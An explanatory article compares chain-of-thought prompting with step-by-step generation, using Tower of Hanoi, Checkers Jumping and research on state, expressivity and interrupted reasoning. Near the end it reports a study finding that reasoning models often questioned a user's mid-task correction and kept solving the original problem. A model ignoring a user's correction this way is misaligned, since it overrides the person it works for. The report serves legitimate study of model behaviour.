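# Step-by-step generation and chain-of-thought prompting: one decision per model call, or the whole task in one response

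## What the two approaches are

Chain-of-thought prompting and step-by-step generation are two ways of using a large language model to do a task with many ordered steps. A large language model is a program that continues an input text, the prompt, by writing a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A model call is one request to the model and the response it returns. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer, all within one response. If the task is long, that response must also contain every step. In step-by-step generation, an ordinary computer program calls the model once per step, records the decision and uses it to build the next call.

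The two methods are easy to confuse because both break a task into steps and both are called "step by step." A small puzzle illustrates the difference.

### Seven moves, in one call or in seven

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the first peg, largest at the bottom, and the player must move them all to the third. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. The player must first move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then move the largest, then put the others back on top of it, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

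Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave language models this puzzle as a whole-task call, meaning a model call that asks for every step of the task in one response. Their prompt explains the rules, numbers the pegs 0 to 2 and the disks from 1 (the smallest) upward, describes the starting and final arrangements, and requests the complete list of moves in a fixed format. With three disks, a correct response contains this list:

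> disk 1 to peg 2; disk 2 to peg 1; disk 1 to peg 1; disk 3 to peg 2; disk 1 to peg 0; disk 2 to peg 2; disk 1 to peg 2

A model that writes a chain of thought would put some working in front of the list. It might note that disk 3 cannot leave peg 0 until disks 1 and 2 are on peg 1, work out the three moves that get them there, move disk 3, and then work out the three moves that bring the smaller disks across. The working and the list arrive together, in one response. (Shojaee and colleagues print the three-disk solution in the prompt itself, as an example of the format, which makes three disks a good illustration and a poor test.)

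A single-step call asks for one decision. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gives such a prompt for the same puzzle. It contains the rules, the number of moves already made, the current arrangement of the disks, and a procedure for finding the next move. If the number of completed moves is even, disk 1 goes to the next peg in a fixed cycle, which for an odd number of disks is 0, 2, 1 and back to 0. If it is odd, the next move is the only legal one that doesn't move disk 1. The model returns one move and the resulting arrangement. The program stores the move, puts the new arrangement into the same prompt template, adds one to the move count and calls the model again. For three disks the loop runs as follows, with the disks on each peg listed from bottom to top.

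| Call | Peg 0 in the prompt | Peg 1 in the prompt | Peg 2 in the prompt | Move in the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty | disk 1 to peg 2 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | empty | 1 | disk 2 to peg 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | disk 1 to peg 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2, 1 | empty | disk 3 to peg 2 |
| 5 | empty | 2, 1 | 3 | disk 1 to peg 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | disk 2 to peg 2 |
| 7 | 1 | empty | 3, 2 | disk 1 to peg 2 |

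The moves are the same as in the whole-task response. But at call 4, for example, the model has no record of the earlier moves, and it only has to produce the move of disk 3 and the resulting arrangement.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, put both arrangements into one formula. Suppose the task has s steps and each call decides m of them, so that the program makes s/m calls. From the current situation x the program builds a prompt φ(x). The model M returns a response r, and two small parsing functions extract from it the actions a and the next situation x′:

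r ∼ M(φ(x)),  a = ψₐ(r),  x′ = ψₓ(r)

The sign ∼ means that the response is sampled at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The program runs these lines once when m = s, which is the whole-task call, and s times when m = 1, which is step-by-step generation. Meyerson and colleagues' system used the m = 1 loop with error correction and solved the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake. Values of m in between are also possible, and the consecutive steps decided in one call are then called a chunk.

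The definition of ψₓ leaves open whether the model or a program works out the next arrangement. In both Pushkin and Abbé's loop and that of Meyerson and colleagues, the model writes it, so a response can contain the right move and still pass a wrong arrangement to the next call. A program could instead apply the move and compute the arrangement. This is easy for a puzzle, and Shojaee and colleagues wrote a simulator that does it in order to score their whole-task responses. For many other tasks, nobody has such a simulator.

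### How many calls, and how much reasoning in each

The best-known chain-of-thought instruction is the sentence "Let's think step by step". Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, placed it after each question, at the start of the model's answer. With a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K set. The "steps" here are sentences in one response, with no program running between them. Kojima and colleagues made two calls per question, but the model solved the problem in the first, and the second only extracted the answer from the finished reasoning in a clean format.

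The two approaches can also be confused because a single-step call can contain a chain of thought. In one single-step response that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, for move 950,202 of the twenty-disk puzzle, the model begins by writing that it will analyze the situation "step-by-step". It then identifies which disk moved last, applies the rule, finds disk 1, names its next peg and writes out the new arrangement. The whole response is 256 tokens long.

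Someone chooses how many model calls to make. How much reasoning the model writes in each call is a separate choice, set either by a person or by the model's training.

| | Answer straight away | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **One call for the whole task** | Plain prompting: one response with seven moves and nothing else | Chain-of-thought prompting: one response with the working and then seven moves |
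| **One call per step** | Bare single-step calls: seven responses, each with only a move and the new arrangement | Single-step calls with reasoning: seven responses, each with a few lines of working before its move |

The columns are two ends of a scale, since working can run from a line to many pages. The evidence on what happens between them, at least in the top row, starts with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers put a few solved examples in the prompt, with the reasoning written out in each. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples left out the reasoning. When they included it, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, accuracy more than doubled for the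 largest models tested.

Two of their other findings are relevant to the table. When the reasoning came after the answer, accuracy stayed at about the level of plain prompting, so the benefit depends on the model writing its reasoning before the answer. On the easiest problems, which need only one operation, chain-of-thought prompting helped very little or reduced accuracy. Single-step calls may still benefit from reasoning, depending on how much each step involves. A single move in Tower of Hanoi, for example, requires the model to check whose turn it is, compare the top disks and rewrite the arrangement.

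As the table shows, an experiment that compares plain whole-task prompting with single-step calls that include reasoning changes two things at once: the number of decisions per call and whether the calls include reasoning. The result cannot show which change made the difference.

### What the model gets to see

The state is the information about the current situation needed to choose the next step. A state-only call gives the model the instructions and the current state, but no earlier steps. A full-history call also includes all earlier steps and their results.

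The information the state must include depends on the instructions as much as on the task. In Tower of Hanoi, the arrangement of the disks is enough in principle, because the shortest solution never repeats an arrangement. But to follow the simple procedure, the model needs to know whether it is disk 1's turn, which is not obvious from the arrangement. Pushkin and Abbé therefore supply the number of completed moves, and Meyerson and colleagues supply the previous move. Theirs is still not a full-history call, since it includes that move only because the rule refers to it.

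The instructions matter just as much, because every call repeats them. Under Meyerson and colleagues' rule, disk 1 cycles through pegs 0, 1 and 2 in that order, which is correct for an even number of disks, such as the twenty they used. With three disks, seven responses that follow the rule exactly will make only legal moves but build the tower on peg 1, which is the wrong peg.

Researchers often use Checkers Jumping alongside Tower of Hanoi, and its state is simpler. It is played on a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red checkers on the left, n blue checkers on the right and one empty cell between them. The goal is to swap the two colors. Red checkers move only to the right and blue ones only to the left. A checker can slide into the empty cell from an adjacent cell or jump into it over exactly one checker of the other color. Pushkin and Abbé's rule for this puzzle is to make any legal move that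 does not create one of three dead-end patterns. Their single-step prompt gives the board but no history of the game, because the rule depends only on the board.

With n checkers of each color, a solution takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. Each of the 2n checkers has to travel n + 1 cells, for a total of 2n(n + 1) cells. Every red checker must pass every blue one, and passing requires a jump, so there are n^2 jumps of two cells each. Slides of one cell each cover the remaining 2n cells, so the total is n^2 + 2n moves, which equals (n + 1)^2 − 1. The puzzle takes 3 moves with one checker of each color, 15 with three and 195 with thirteen. The length grows far more slowly than in Tower of Hanoi, where eight disks need 255 moves.

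If call 4 in the Hanoi loop used the full history, its prompt would list the first three moves and the arrangement after each. The model would then have much the same text in front of it as in a whole-task response that has just reached its fourth move, except that a program has handled each move and could have checked it. Some tasks leave little choice but to include the history, because a short description of the current state is hard to write when nobody can predict which earlier details will matter later.

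### Where the methods came from

Feeding one call's output into another is a slightly older idea than chain-of-thought prompting. Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) called it chaining in *AI Chains*, which first circulated in 2021. A complex task is broken into smaller steps, an independent run of the model completes each step, and the output of one or more steps becomes input to the next. In their main example, a user wants to make blunt feedback on a presentation friendlier and more useful. One call extracts the separate problems, another suggests improvements for each, and a last one composes the paragraph. Twenty people tried both a chain and a single prompt with the same underlying model, and got better results with the chain about 82% of the time. However, participants could edit the intermediate results, so the figure measures people and model working together and is weaker evidence of what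 a program would achieve alone. Each step in the chain also has its own prompt, while the Hanoi loop uses one template throughout.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2023, dating from 2022) tested a method closer to step-by-step generation. In least-to-most prompting, the model first lists simpler subproblems. A program then submits them one at a time and adds each question and answer to the next prompt, so these are full-history calls. One test was to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". The subproblems were successively longer beginnings of the list. On four-word lists, least-to-most prompting was right 94.0% of the time and chain-of-thought prompting 84.2%. On twelve-word lists, the figures were 74.0% and 31.8%. Giving chain-of-thought prompting more and better examples raised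 its accuracy on the twelve-word lists only to 38.4%. The model wrote out reasoning under both methods, so this comparison is mostly within the right-hand column of the table, although least-to-most prompting also had a ready-made list of subproblems to help it.

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a more tightly controlled comparison. Its method gives each kind of subtask its own prompt, and a controlling program passes results between them. The task was to take a given letter, such as the third, from every word in a list and join the letters up. Khot and colleagues also tested ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and a version in which the model wrote out the same substeps in a single response. As the lists grew to five words, decomposed prompting stayed close to 100% accuracy while both chain-of-thought versions fell noticeably, so writing out the right steps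 was evidently not enough. The number of calls may not explain the whole difference, though, because a separate prompt for each subtask also leaves room for more examples of it, which Khot and colleagues give as a reason for their method's success.

All of these results come from models of the GPT-3 generation, and the labels that survive from that period can mislead, so it is safer to classify a method by its number of model calls. In *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) put chain-of-thought prompting in a family called "thought generation" and the methods of Zhou and Khot in another called "decomposition", while noting that the two resemble each other. But the decomposition family also includes plan-and-solve prompting, a single instruction to make a plan and then carry it out, normally in one response. Least-to-most prompting comes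 in both forms. For GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues merged the list of subproblems and their solutions into one call. Pushkin and Abbé later described the method as typically running within a single response, which is true of the GSM8K version but not the last-letter one.

### What reasoning models changed

Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, without needing a prompt such as "Let's think step by step". Shojaee and colleagues trace the approach to OpenAI's o1 and to DeepSeek-R1, an openly published model. Its developers used reinforcement learning, rewarding responses whose answers a program could verify as correct. For reasoning models, the right-hand column of the table is the default. To make a bare call, a user has to switch the reasoning off, where the model allows it.

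The amount of reasoning has also become a setting, which controls how much the model writes before it answers. Pushkin and Abbé ran two OpenAI reasoning models, o4-mini and GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort in both single-step and whole-task calls. The program still determines the number of calls.

Shojaee and colleagues measured what built-in reasoning adds to whole-task calls by comparing closely related models with and without it, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On middle-sized puzzles, reasoning gave a clear advantage. On large puzzles, both versions eventually failed completely, although the reasoning versions did so only at larger sizes. These were early-2025 models, and stronger ones have come out since, so the sizes at which they failed may not be limits today.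 The comparison does show that more reasoning within one call can extend what the call achieves without making it equally reliable at every length.

In the chain-of-thought prompting of 2022, the reasoning was part of the visible response, but some reasoning models do not show it. Shojaee and colleagues chose Claude and DeepSeek models for most of their experiments because OpenAI's o-series did not give them access to the reasoning. A whole-task call to a model with hidden reasoning may return seven moves without any working. With single-step calls the working is also hidden, but the program receives each move, and the arrangement after it, before the next call begins.

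## What each approach asks of the model

With one decision per call, the program receives each move before the next call begins, so it can do some of the work that a whole-task call leaves to the model.

### Who does what

In a whole-task call, the model has to choose every step and keep track of the current state itself, because nothing outside the response records it. Meyerson and colleagues note that a whole-task response only has to contain the moves, so the arrangement of the disks may never appear in it. The model must then locate a disk by finding that disk's last move in its own list. In the shortest solution for ten disks, disk 8 first moves at move 128 and then only every 256 moves, so its last move can be more than 250 moves back. A model that writes a chain of thought can avoid this search by writing out the arrangement as it goes, but this makes the response longer.

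The model must also keep to the format for all 1,023 moves and end the list after the last one.

A single-step call requires less of the model than doing the whole task in one response, because the model only has to read a state and choose one action. But in Meyerson and colleagues' loop, the model also has to write the next arrangement, copying out twenty disk numbers with one of them in a new place, so at each step it can choose the wrong move or miscopy the arrangement.

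The program does the rest, including ending the run. Meyerson and colleagues knew the length of the solution in advance, so their program loops for that number of steps. If the length is unknown, the program has to test whether the goal has been reached or ask the model, which makes the model partly responsible for ending the run.

| Duty | Whole-task call | Single-step call |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the steps | Model, all in one response | Model, one per response |
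| Keeping the instructions in view | Model, as its own text grows between them and the current step | Program, which repeats them in every prompt |
| Storing the state | Model, in its own text | Program |
| Updating the state | Model | Model, or the program if it can apply the rules itself |
| Keeping the format | Model, over the whole list | Model, for one answer |
| Recording the steps | Model: the response is the record | Program |
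| Ending the response | Model, after the last step | Model, after one step |
| Ending the task | Model, by ending the response | Program |

### One pass through the loop

In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the function φ builds the prompt from a template. The template's fixed text gives the rules, the procedure and the required answer format, and its two gaps hold the previous move and the current arrangement. The extractors ψₐ and ψₓ are short pieces of code that search the response for the labels "move =" and "next_state =" and read the lists that follow. Only these lists from the response go into the next prompt.

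At call 4 of the three-disk run, a state in this form would contain the arrangement (disk 3 on peg 0, disks 2 and 1 on peg 1) and the previous move (disk 1 to peg 1). ψₐ would extract the next move (disk 3 to peg 2) from the response. That move and the resulting arrangement would form the state for call 5.

If the program itself applies the task's rules, code for those rules replaces ψₓ. Otherwise, the program can check very little. The stricter of Meyerson and colleagues' two parsers requires three whole numbers for the move and an arrangement in which each disk from 1 to 20 appears exactly once, but an illegal move in the correct format still passes.

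### Stopping after one step

A single-step call requires the model to stop after one action, which models do not always do. In *Watch Your Steps*, Cohen and Cohen (2024) wrote the worked examples in their prompts as the printed log of an imaginary Python program. The log shows each step as a named function with its inputs and the value it returned. For a new question, the model writes a complete new log, which makes this a whole-task call. Cohen and Cohen turned it into a single-step call by changing the last line of the prompt to request just one function. A common failure was that the model wrote the requested step and then continued with steps that might plausibly follow. This may happen because the prompt's main examples are complete logs.

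They used two remedies, adding short examples of the single step to the prompt and changing the extractor to read the first value that the requested function returned instead of the last line of the response. Across 16 kinds of step whose answers code could check, accuracy was 91.0% with both remedies, 87.9% without the added examples and 86.9% without the new extractor. For one step, rewriting an arithmetic expression, the new extractor raised accuracy from 16.7% to 73.3%, so most of the apparent failures on that step had been correct answers with more text after them. These figures, from a 2024 Anthropic model, measure how running on past the answer affects accuracy, but not how often it happens.

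Meyerson and colleagues' extractors take the last move and the last arrangement in the response, which suits a model that reasons first and answers at the end. But if the model went on to make a second move in the same response, the loop could continue from a correct arrangement with the first move missing from its record.

### When the state is enough

In a state-only loop, what the model wrote in earlier calls reaches the next call only through the state. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses h for the complete record of a run so far and Π(h) for the part of it that the model sees. Π(h) is all of h in a full-history call and just the state in a state-only call. Other choices of Π keep only the most recent text or retrieve selected passages.

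State-only calls can work if any two histories with the same Π(h) require the same next action. The state must also contain whatever the model or the program needs to produce the next state, or the condition will fail at a later call.

Suppose a program plans the menu for a large party over forty calls. The customer's first message mentions that one guest is allergic to nuts, but the state lists only the dishes chosen so far and the money left. When the model chooses a dessert at call 30, the state is the same as it would be without the allergy. The model can't infer the allergy, however much it reasons within the call, and may choose an almond cake that would be dangerous for that guest. The designer can fix this by copying the allergy into the state or the fixed instructions, but someone first has to recognize that it will matter.

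Cohen and Cohen deliberately created a small version of this failure. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence about sports is plausible, such as one about a soccer player scoring a touchdown. It names the player's sport, names the sport the action belongs to, and compares the two. Cohen and Cohen removed the player's sport from the comparison's inputs. When the model had the complete log, this made no significant difference (98.4% accuracy, compared with 97.4% before), because the sport still appeared a few lines earlier. When they ran the comparison in a separate call with only its stated input, the result matched the original only 56.8% of the time, little better than chance.

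They then put the result of the separate call back into the log and had the model finish it. Accuracy was again 97.4%. The model often added a second comparison, this time with the earlier text in view, and got it right. A state-only loop can't make this repair because the model has no earlier text to look at.

A complete state does not guarantee that the model will do as well on the step alone. Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if the distribution of its output Yᵢ depends only on which step it is, Fᵢ, and its stated inputs, Xᵢ:

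P(Yᵢ | Fᵢ, Xᵢ) = P(Yᵢ | everything earlier in the log, Fᵢ, Xᵢ)

Forcing a step to be modular, by running it in a separate call, significantly changed the results for only three of 25 steps from language tasks, and one of those changes may be an artifact of the test. But on the 16 steps that code could check, the model was right 97.5% of the time inside a complete log and 91.0% in separate calls. Ten kinds of step were less accurate in separate calls, and none was more accurate. Ordinary code could compute these answers from the stated inputs, so missing information cannot explain the gap. The rest of the log must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing the model more examples of the same operation. This counts against single-step calls, although these logs were fairly short, and long or faulty histories can also do harm.

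### Why written steps help at all

Most current large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A layer can process every position in the text at once, but it can only build on what the layer below has computed. A model with 60 layers therefore has about 60 sequential stages of computation per token. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input adds parallel computation but no more stages. To get more stages, the model has to write a token and read it back as input to the next pass.

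One example task is to find the final order of five cups in a row after a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges all five. The obvious method is to apply the instructions one after another, but n can grow while the number of layers in the model stays the same. A model that writes down the order after each instruction only has to make one small update at a time.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, if its internal vectors grow slightly with the length of the input. They also trained small transformers on rearrangement problems like the cups, on repeated squaring and on evaluating logic circuits. Models that wrote out steps needed only a few layers to solve these problems, while models that didn't needed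 many layers or failed. Addition modulo a fixed number, which is easy to do in parallel, did not need written steps, and one layer was enough for the simplest case.

The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a number of steps proportional to log n adds little. With a number proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cup problem is an example, with 120 possible orders as its states. If the number of steps may be any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The central result is

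TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

For any yes-or-no problem that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can solve in t(n) steps, some transformer can solve it by writing t(n) tokens. The proof uses an idealized form of attention, the operation by which a transformer looks up earlier text. It shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The claim that transformers cannot do the same without written steps rests on standard but unproved assumptions about parallel computation.

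He and colleagues tested what an already trained model loses without its chain. They used a version of the cup problem with only 60 of the 120 rearrangements, and small transformers that wrote out a running result solved it at every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased the chain before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, 1 in 60. Among models trained to write chains of different lengths, only those that wrote one step per instruction solved the task. Erasing the chains of open reasoning models lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. A state-only loop also deletes the model's working after every call, so the state has to carry forward whatever that working established.

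A long task is not necessarily serial in this sense. In Tower of Hanoi, disk k moves at the odd multiples of 2^(k−1), so the move number determines which disk moves, and a similar calculation gives the pegs. So a model that makes a mistake at move 300 has not necessarily run out of serial computation.

### A loop of calls extends computation too

The next pass can use a written result as input whether the result appears earlier in the same response or in the prompt of a new call. In the cup problem, a program could make one call per instruction, and each response could contain only the new order. The number of calls has to grow with the task. A proof by He and colleagues shows that any fixed number of passes is still a computation of fixed depth, even when later passes read the output of earlier ones.

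Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, analyze a method that is formally close to a loop of state-only calls. The model writes a stretch of reasoning that ends in a summary, starts again with only the summary in view, and repeats until it reaches an answer. They compare this with an unbroken chain of thought for simulating a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s cells of memory. Both methods use a total number of tokens about proportional to t, but the text the model has to read grows in proportion to t with an unbroken chain and only in proportion to s with summaries. In the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, for example, the arrangement of the disks takes twenty numbers to record, while the list of moves has 1,048,575 entries.

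In the proof, each stretch of reasoning is about as long as the summary it starts from. Summarizing less often would let the text grow, and summarizing after every step would raise the total to roughly t × s tokens. Single-step calls in which the model writes the next state are like summarizing after every step, because the model rewrites the whole arrangement to record one move.

Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trying digits and backtracking. Six-layer models with summaries solved very hard puzzles reliably. Six-layer models with an unbroken chain did badly on long searches, even at lengths they had seen in training. Without summaries, models needed eight layers to do well. A larger model with summaries, trained only on searches of up to 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between 1 and 9 million tokens each. These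 models had learned one known procedure whose state never grows, so the result shows what a loop can do when the right state is known in advance.

A program can also store more than one state. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes models that start a new call for a subproblem and receive only its answer. In Tower of Hanoi, a call to move ten disks could start another to move the top nine out of the way. The program keeps unfinished calls outside the model's context, so calls can nest as deeply as the task requires while the text the model reads in each call stays limited in length.

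### Splitting one large choice into small ones

Serial computation is one explanation of why steps help. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer another, which concerns the number of options at each choice. They treat answering a question as classification, meaning the choice of one class out of m. If the model learned from D examples, and d is the number of dimensions along which inputs effectively vary, they argue that the error grows as

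E ∝ m^(2/d) · D^(−1/d)

If the model reaches one of N possible answers through n successive choices with m options each, then N = mⁿ. The error of the whole chain is at most the sum of the errors of its choices, and that sum is proportional to n · m^(2/d). If the model chooses the answer directly, the error is proportional to N^(2/d).

Suppose the answer is a square on a chessboard, so N = 64, and let d = 3. The model could name the square at once, or name its row and then its column. It could also pick a quarter of the board, then a quarter of that, then one of the four remaining squares, or halve the set of possible squares six times.

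| Choices | Options per choice | Relative error, n · m^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 9.5 |

Splitting the task helps at first because each choice becomes much easier, but too many splits hurt because every extra choice is another chance to go wrong. The best number of options per choice is m* = e^(d/2), about 4.5 here, and the best number of choices is (2/d) ln N, about 2.8. With only four possible answers, a direct choice gives 2.5 and two choices between two options give 3.2, so even the first split makes the result worse.

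The same threshold, m*, determines whether longer reasoning helps. Nadgir and colleagues model extra thinking as a chain that is r times longer than necessary, with several routes to each answer, which reduces the effective number of options per choice from m to m^(1/r). Extra length helps up to the best depth if a task has more than m* options per choice, but any extra length raises the error if it has fewer. In the chessboard example, going from two choices to three lowers the error, and going from three to six raises it.

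Nadgir and colleagues tested this on language models with prompts that produced shorter or longer reasoning. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and another set of mathematics problems, and DeepSeek-V3 on competition problems. Error was generally lowest at a middle length, although no length was clearly best on the hardest competition problems. They do not regard this as proof. The prompts for longer reasoning also told the model to check each step twice, so length was not the only thing that changed. The theory applies only to tasks with definite answers, where the model can already tell which next steps are plausible, and m is hard to measure for real tasks.

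The formula counts choices, and moving each choice into its own call doesn't change their number. It is therefore more useful for deciding how much a model should reason within a call than how many calls to make. Tower of Hanoi never offers more than three legal moves, which is below the threshold when d is greater than about 2.2. By this theory, long reasoning about a single move would then do harm, although the count leaves out the work of rewriting the arrangement. The theory also assumes that d stays constant as the text grows, which Nadgir and colleagues found to be roughly true for one model on GSM8K. It therefore leaves out any way a long history could make a late choice harder than the same choice in a fresh call.

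## What remains usable when a run stops or goes wrong

Long runs often end early or go wrong. A response reaches its token limit, a server crashes, someone needs the result now, or the model makes a mistake halfway through. The work done before that point is the prefix, and it is usable under three conditions. It has to consist of complete steps. Someone has to be able to tell which step the work is correct up to. And to continue from there instead of starting over, they need a record of the state at that step or a way to reconstruct it.

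Step-by-step generation meets the first condition by design. It usually meets the third too, because the program already holds the state it needs to build the next prompt. It meets the second only with some kind of check, because the record contains whatever the model returned, right or wrong.

### An error at move 400

In the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves, the first 399 correct moves leave disks 10, 7, 6 and 5 on peg 0, disks 9 and 8 on peg 1, and disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 on peg 2. Three moves are then legal. Disk 1 can go to either of the other pegs, or disk 5 can go to peg 1. Moving disk 5 is correct.

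Suppose a model writes the whole list of moves in one response, and move 400 puts disk 5 on peg 2, on top of disk 1. Nothing interrupts the model, so it writes another 623 moves. A user who learns only that the list fails to solve the puzzle has no reason to trust any of it, although the first 399 moves are fine. A simulator like the one Shojaee and colleagues wrote could recover those moves by replaying the list until it reached the illegal one. The last 623 are useless either way, because they continue from an arrangement the rules don't allow.

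With single-step calls and a legality check, the program rejects the same move before recording it. It still has the arrangement after move 399, so it can make call 400 again, and the mistake has cost one call. (A second attempt won't always help, since a model can be wrong about the same step almost every time.)

The third case is worse. If the model moves disk 1 to peg 0 at move 400, the move is legal, so the program records it and continues. Because 400 completed moves is an even number, Pushkin and Abbé's rule then moves disk 1 again, to peg 1, which restores the arrangement after move 398. From here on, a model that follows the rule perfectly will move only disks 1 and 2, in a cycle that repeats every six moves. The program stops after 1,023 legal moves, with the other eight disks where they were at move 400.

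A legality check can never catch this. But the shortest solution never repeats an arrangement, so a program that compares each new arrangement with all the earlier ones would find the repetition at move 401 and could go back to move 398. To do this, it needs the earlier states as well as the latest one. Earlier states matter even more in Checkers Jumping, because once a legal but wrong move has led to a dead end, the run can continue only from an earlier position.

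### When a response breaks off

A whole-task response can also leave a usable prefix if the model writes the arrangement after each move. If the token limit cuts off such a response in the middle of move 400, the user can delete the incomplete line and start a new call from the arrangement after move 399. Whether the prefix is usable therefore depends more on what the record contains than on the number of calls. A program that reads the response as it arrives could also check each move and stop the model at the first illegal one. Any check has to cover the arrangements as well as the moves, because the model wrote both.

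A chain of thought that leads to a single answer is more fragile, because the answer comes last and a response that breaks off may not include it. In Wei and colleagues' cafeteria problem, a response that stops after 23 − 20 = 3 contains a correct step but not the final number of apples.

The reasoning may still be useful, because a second call could continue it or produce the best answer so far. The likely quality of that answer depends on how quality grows with the amount of work done.

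### Quality against time

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for an algorithm that can stop at any point and return a result, whose value depends on how long the algorithm has run. They studied planning under varying deadlines, where even a reasonably fast method may be too slow and the program needs the best answer it can find in the time it has. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys how to control systems built from several such algorithms, for problems where computing the optimal answer is impossible or not worth the computation.

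Each algorithm has a curve of quality against time. If a route planner finds some route in a second and then keeps improving it, its curve rises early and flattens out. Researchers also distinguish interruptible algorithms, which can stop without warning, from contract algorithms, which need to know the deadline in advance. A model that receives a token budget in its prompt is in the position of a contract algorithm, and one whose user suddenly presses "stop" is in the position of an interruptible one.

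Tasks with many steps also have such curves, and dividing the work into single-step calls does not change their shape. If the task is to convert 1,000 files to another format, 500 converted files are worth about half as much as 1,000, so the curve is close to a straight line. In Tower of Hanoi, the curve stays at zero until the last move, because a partly moved tower is no use to someone who wants the tower on peg 2. The first 399 moves are useful only if the run resumes, in which case they save 39% of the work.

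For some tasks, stopping partway is worse than never starting. A payment takes money from one account and adds it to another, and if the run stops in between, the customer is worse off. The usual remedy is to combine the two operations into a single step that happens completely or not at all. The designer of a loop therefore has to check, for each boundary between steps, whether it would be acceptable for the run to stop there permanently.

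### Interrupting a reasoning model

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, measured this curve for single responses. They let open-weight reasoning models, such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, finish solving mathematics and programming problems, then cut the reasoning at points between 10% and 90% of its length and made the model continue from the cut. In one version they closed the reasoning section, so that the model had to answer. In a stricter one they also began the answer in its required format, which left no room for further working. They chose open-weight models because the interfaces of closed ones don't let users interrupt the reasoning and continue from it. Users of closed models therefore often can't recover the reasoning from a broken-off response.

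The models behaved almost like anytime algorithms, in that later cuts generally gave more accurate answers. But on the harder problems, early cuts led to final answers up to ten times as long as usual, because the models carried on reasoning inside the answer. In programming tasks, they often did this in the code comments, even with the strict version. In mathematics, the strict version usually shortened the answers but made them less accurate. Wu and colleagues point out that a plot of accuracy against reasoning tokens leaves out the reasoning inside the answer, so early stopping appears to save more tokens than it does.

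Asking a model to hurry could be worse than cutting it off. When Wu and colleagues inserted an instruction to answer faster, accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on hard ones. Most of the loss came from what they call panic, in which the model ends its reasoning almost immediately. A prompting method that keeps reasoning short raised Qwen3-8B's rate of panic on competition mathematics from 3.8% to 13.1%.

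Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when the task changes partway through, such as when the user corrects a number in the problem. Accuracy fell by up to 60% if the correction came late, and the models often questioned the correction and continued with the original problem. Adding a short passage after the correction, written as if the model had confirmed that the correction came from the user, solved this on the two easier mathematics sets but only partly on competition problems and programming. With the passage added, continuing usually still took fewer tokens than starting again. In a single-step loop, the program could put the corrected number into the next prompt, with no half-finished reasoning to contradict it. Any earlier steps based on the wrong number would still need fixing. Wu and colleagues studied only single responses, so their results do not show how much a single-step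 loop would help.

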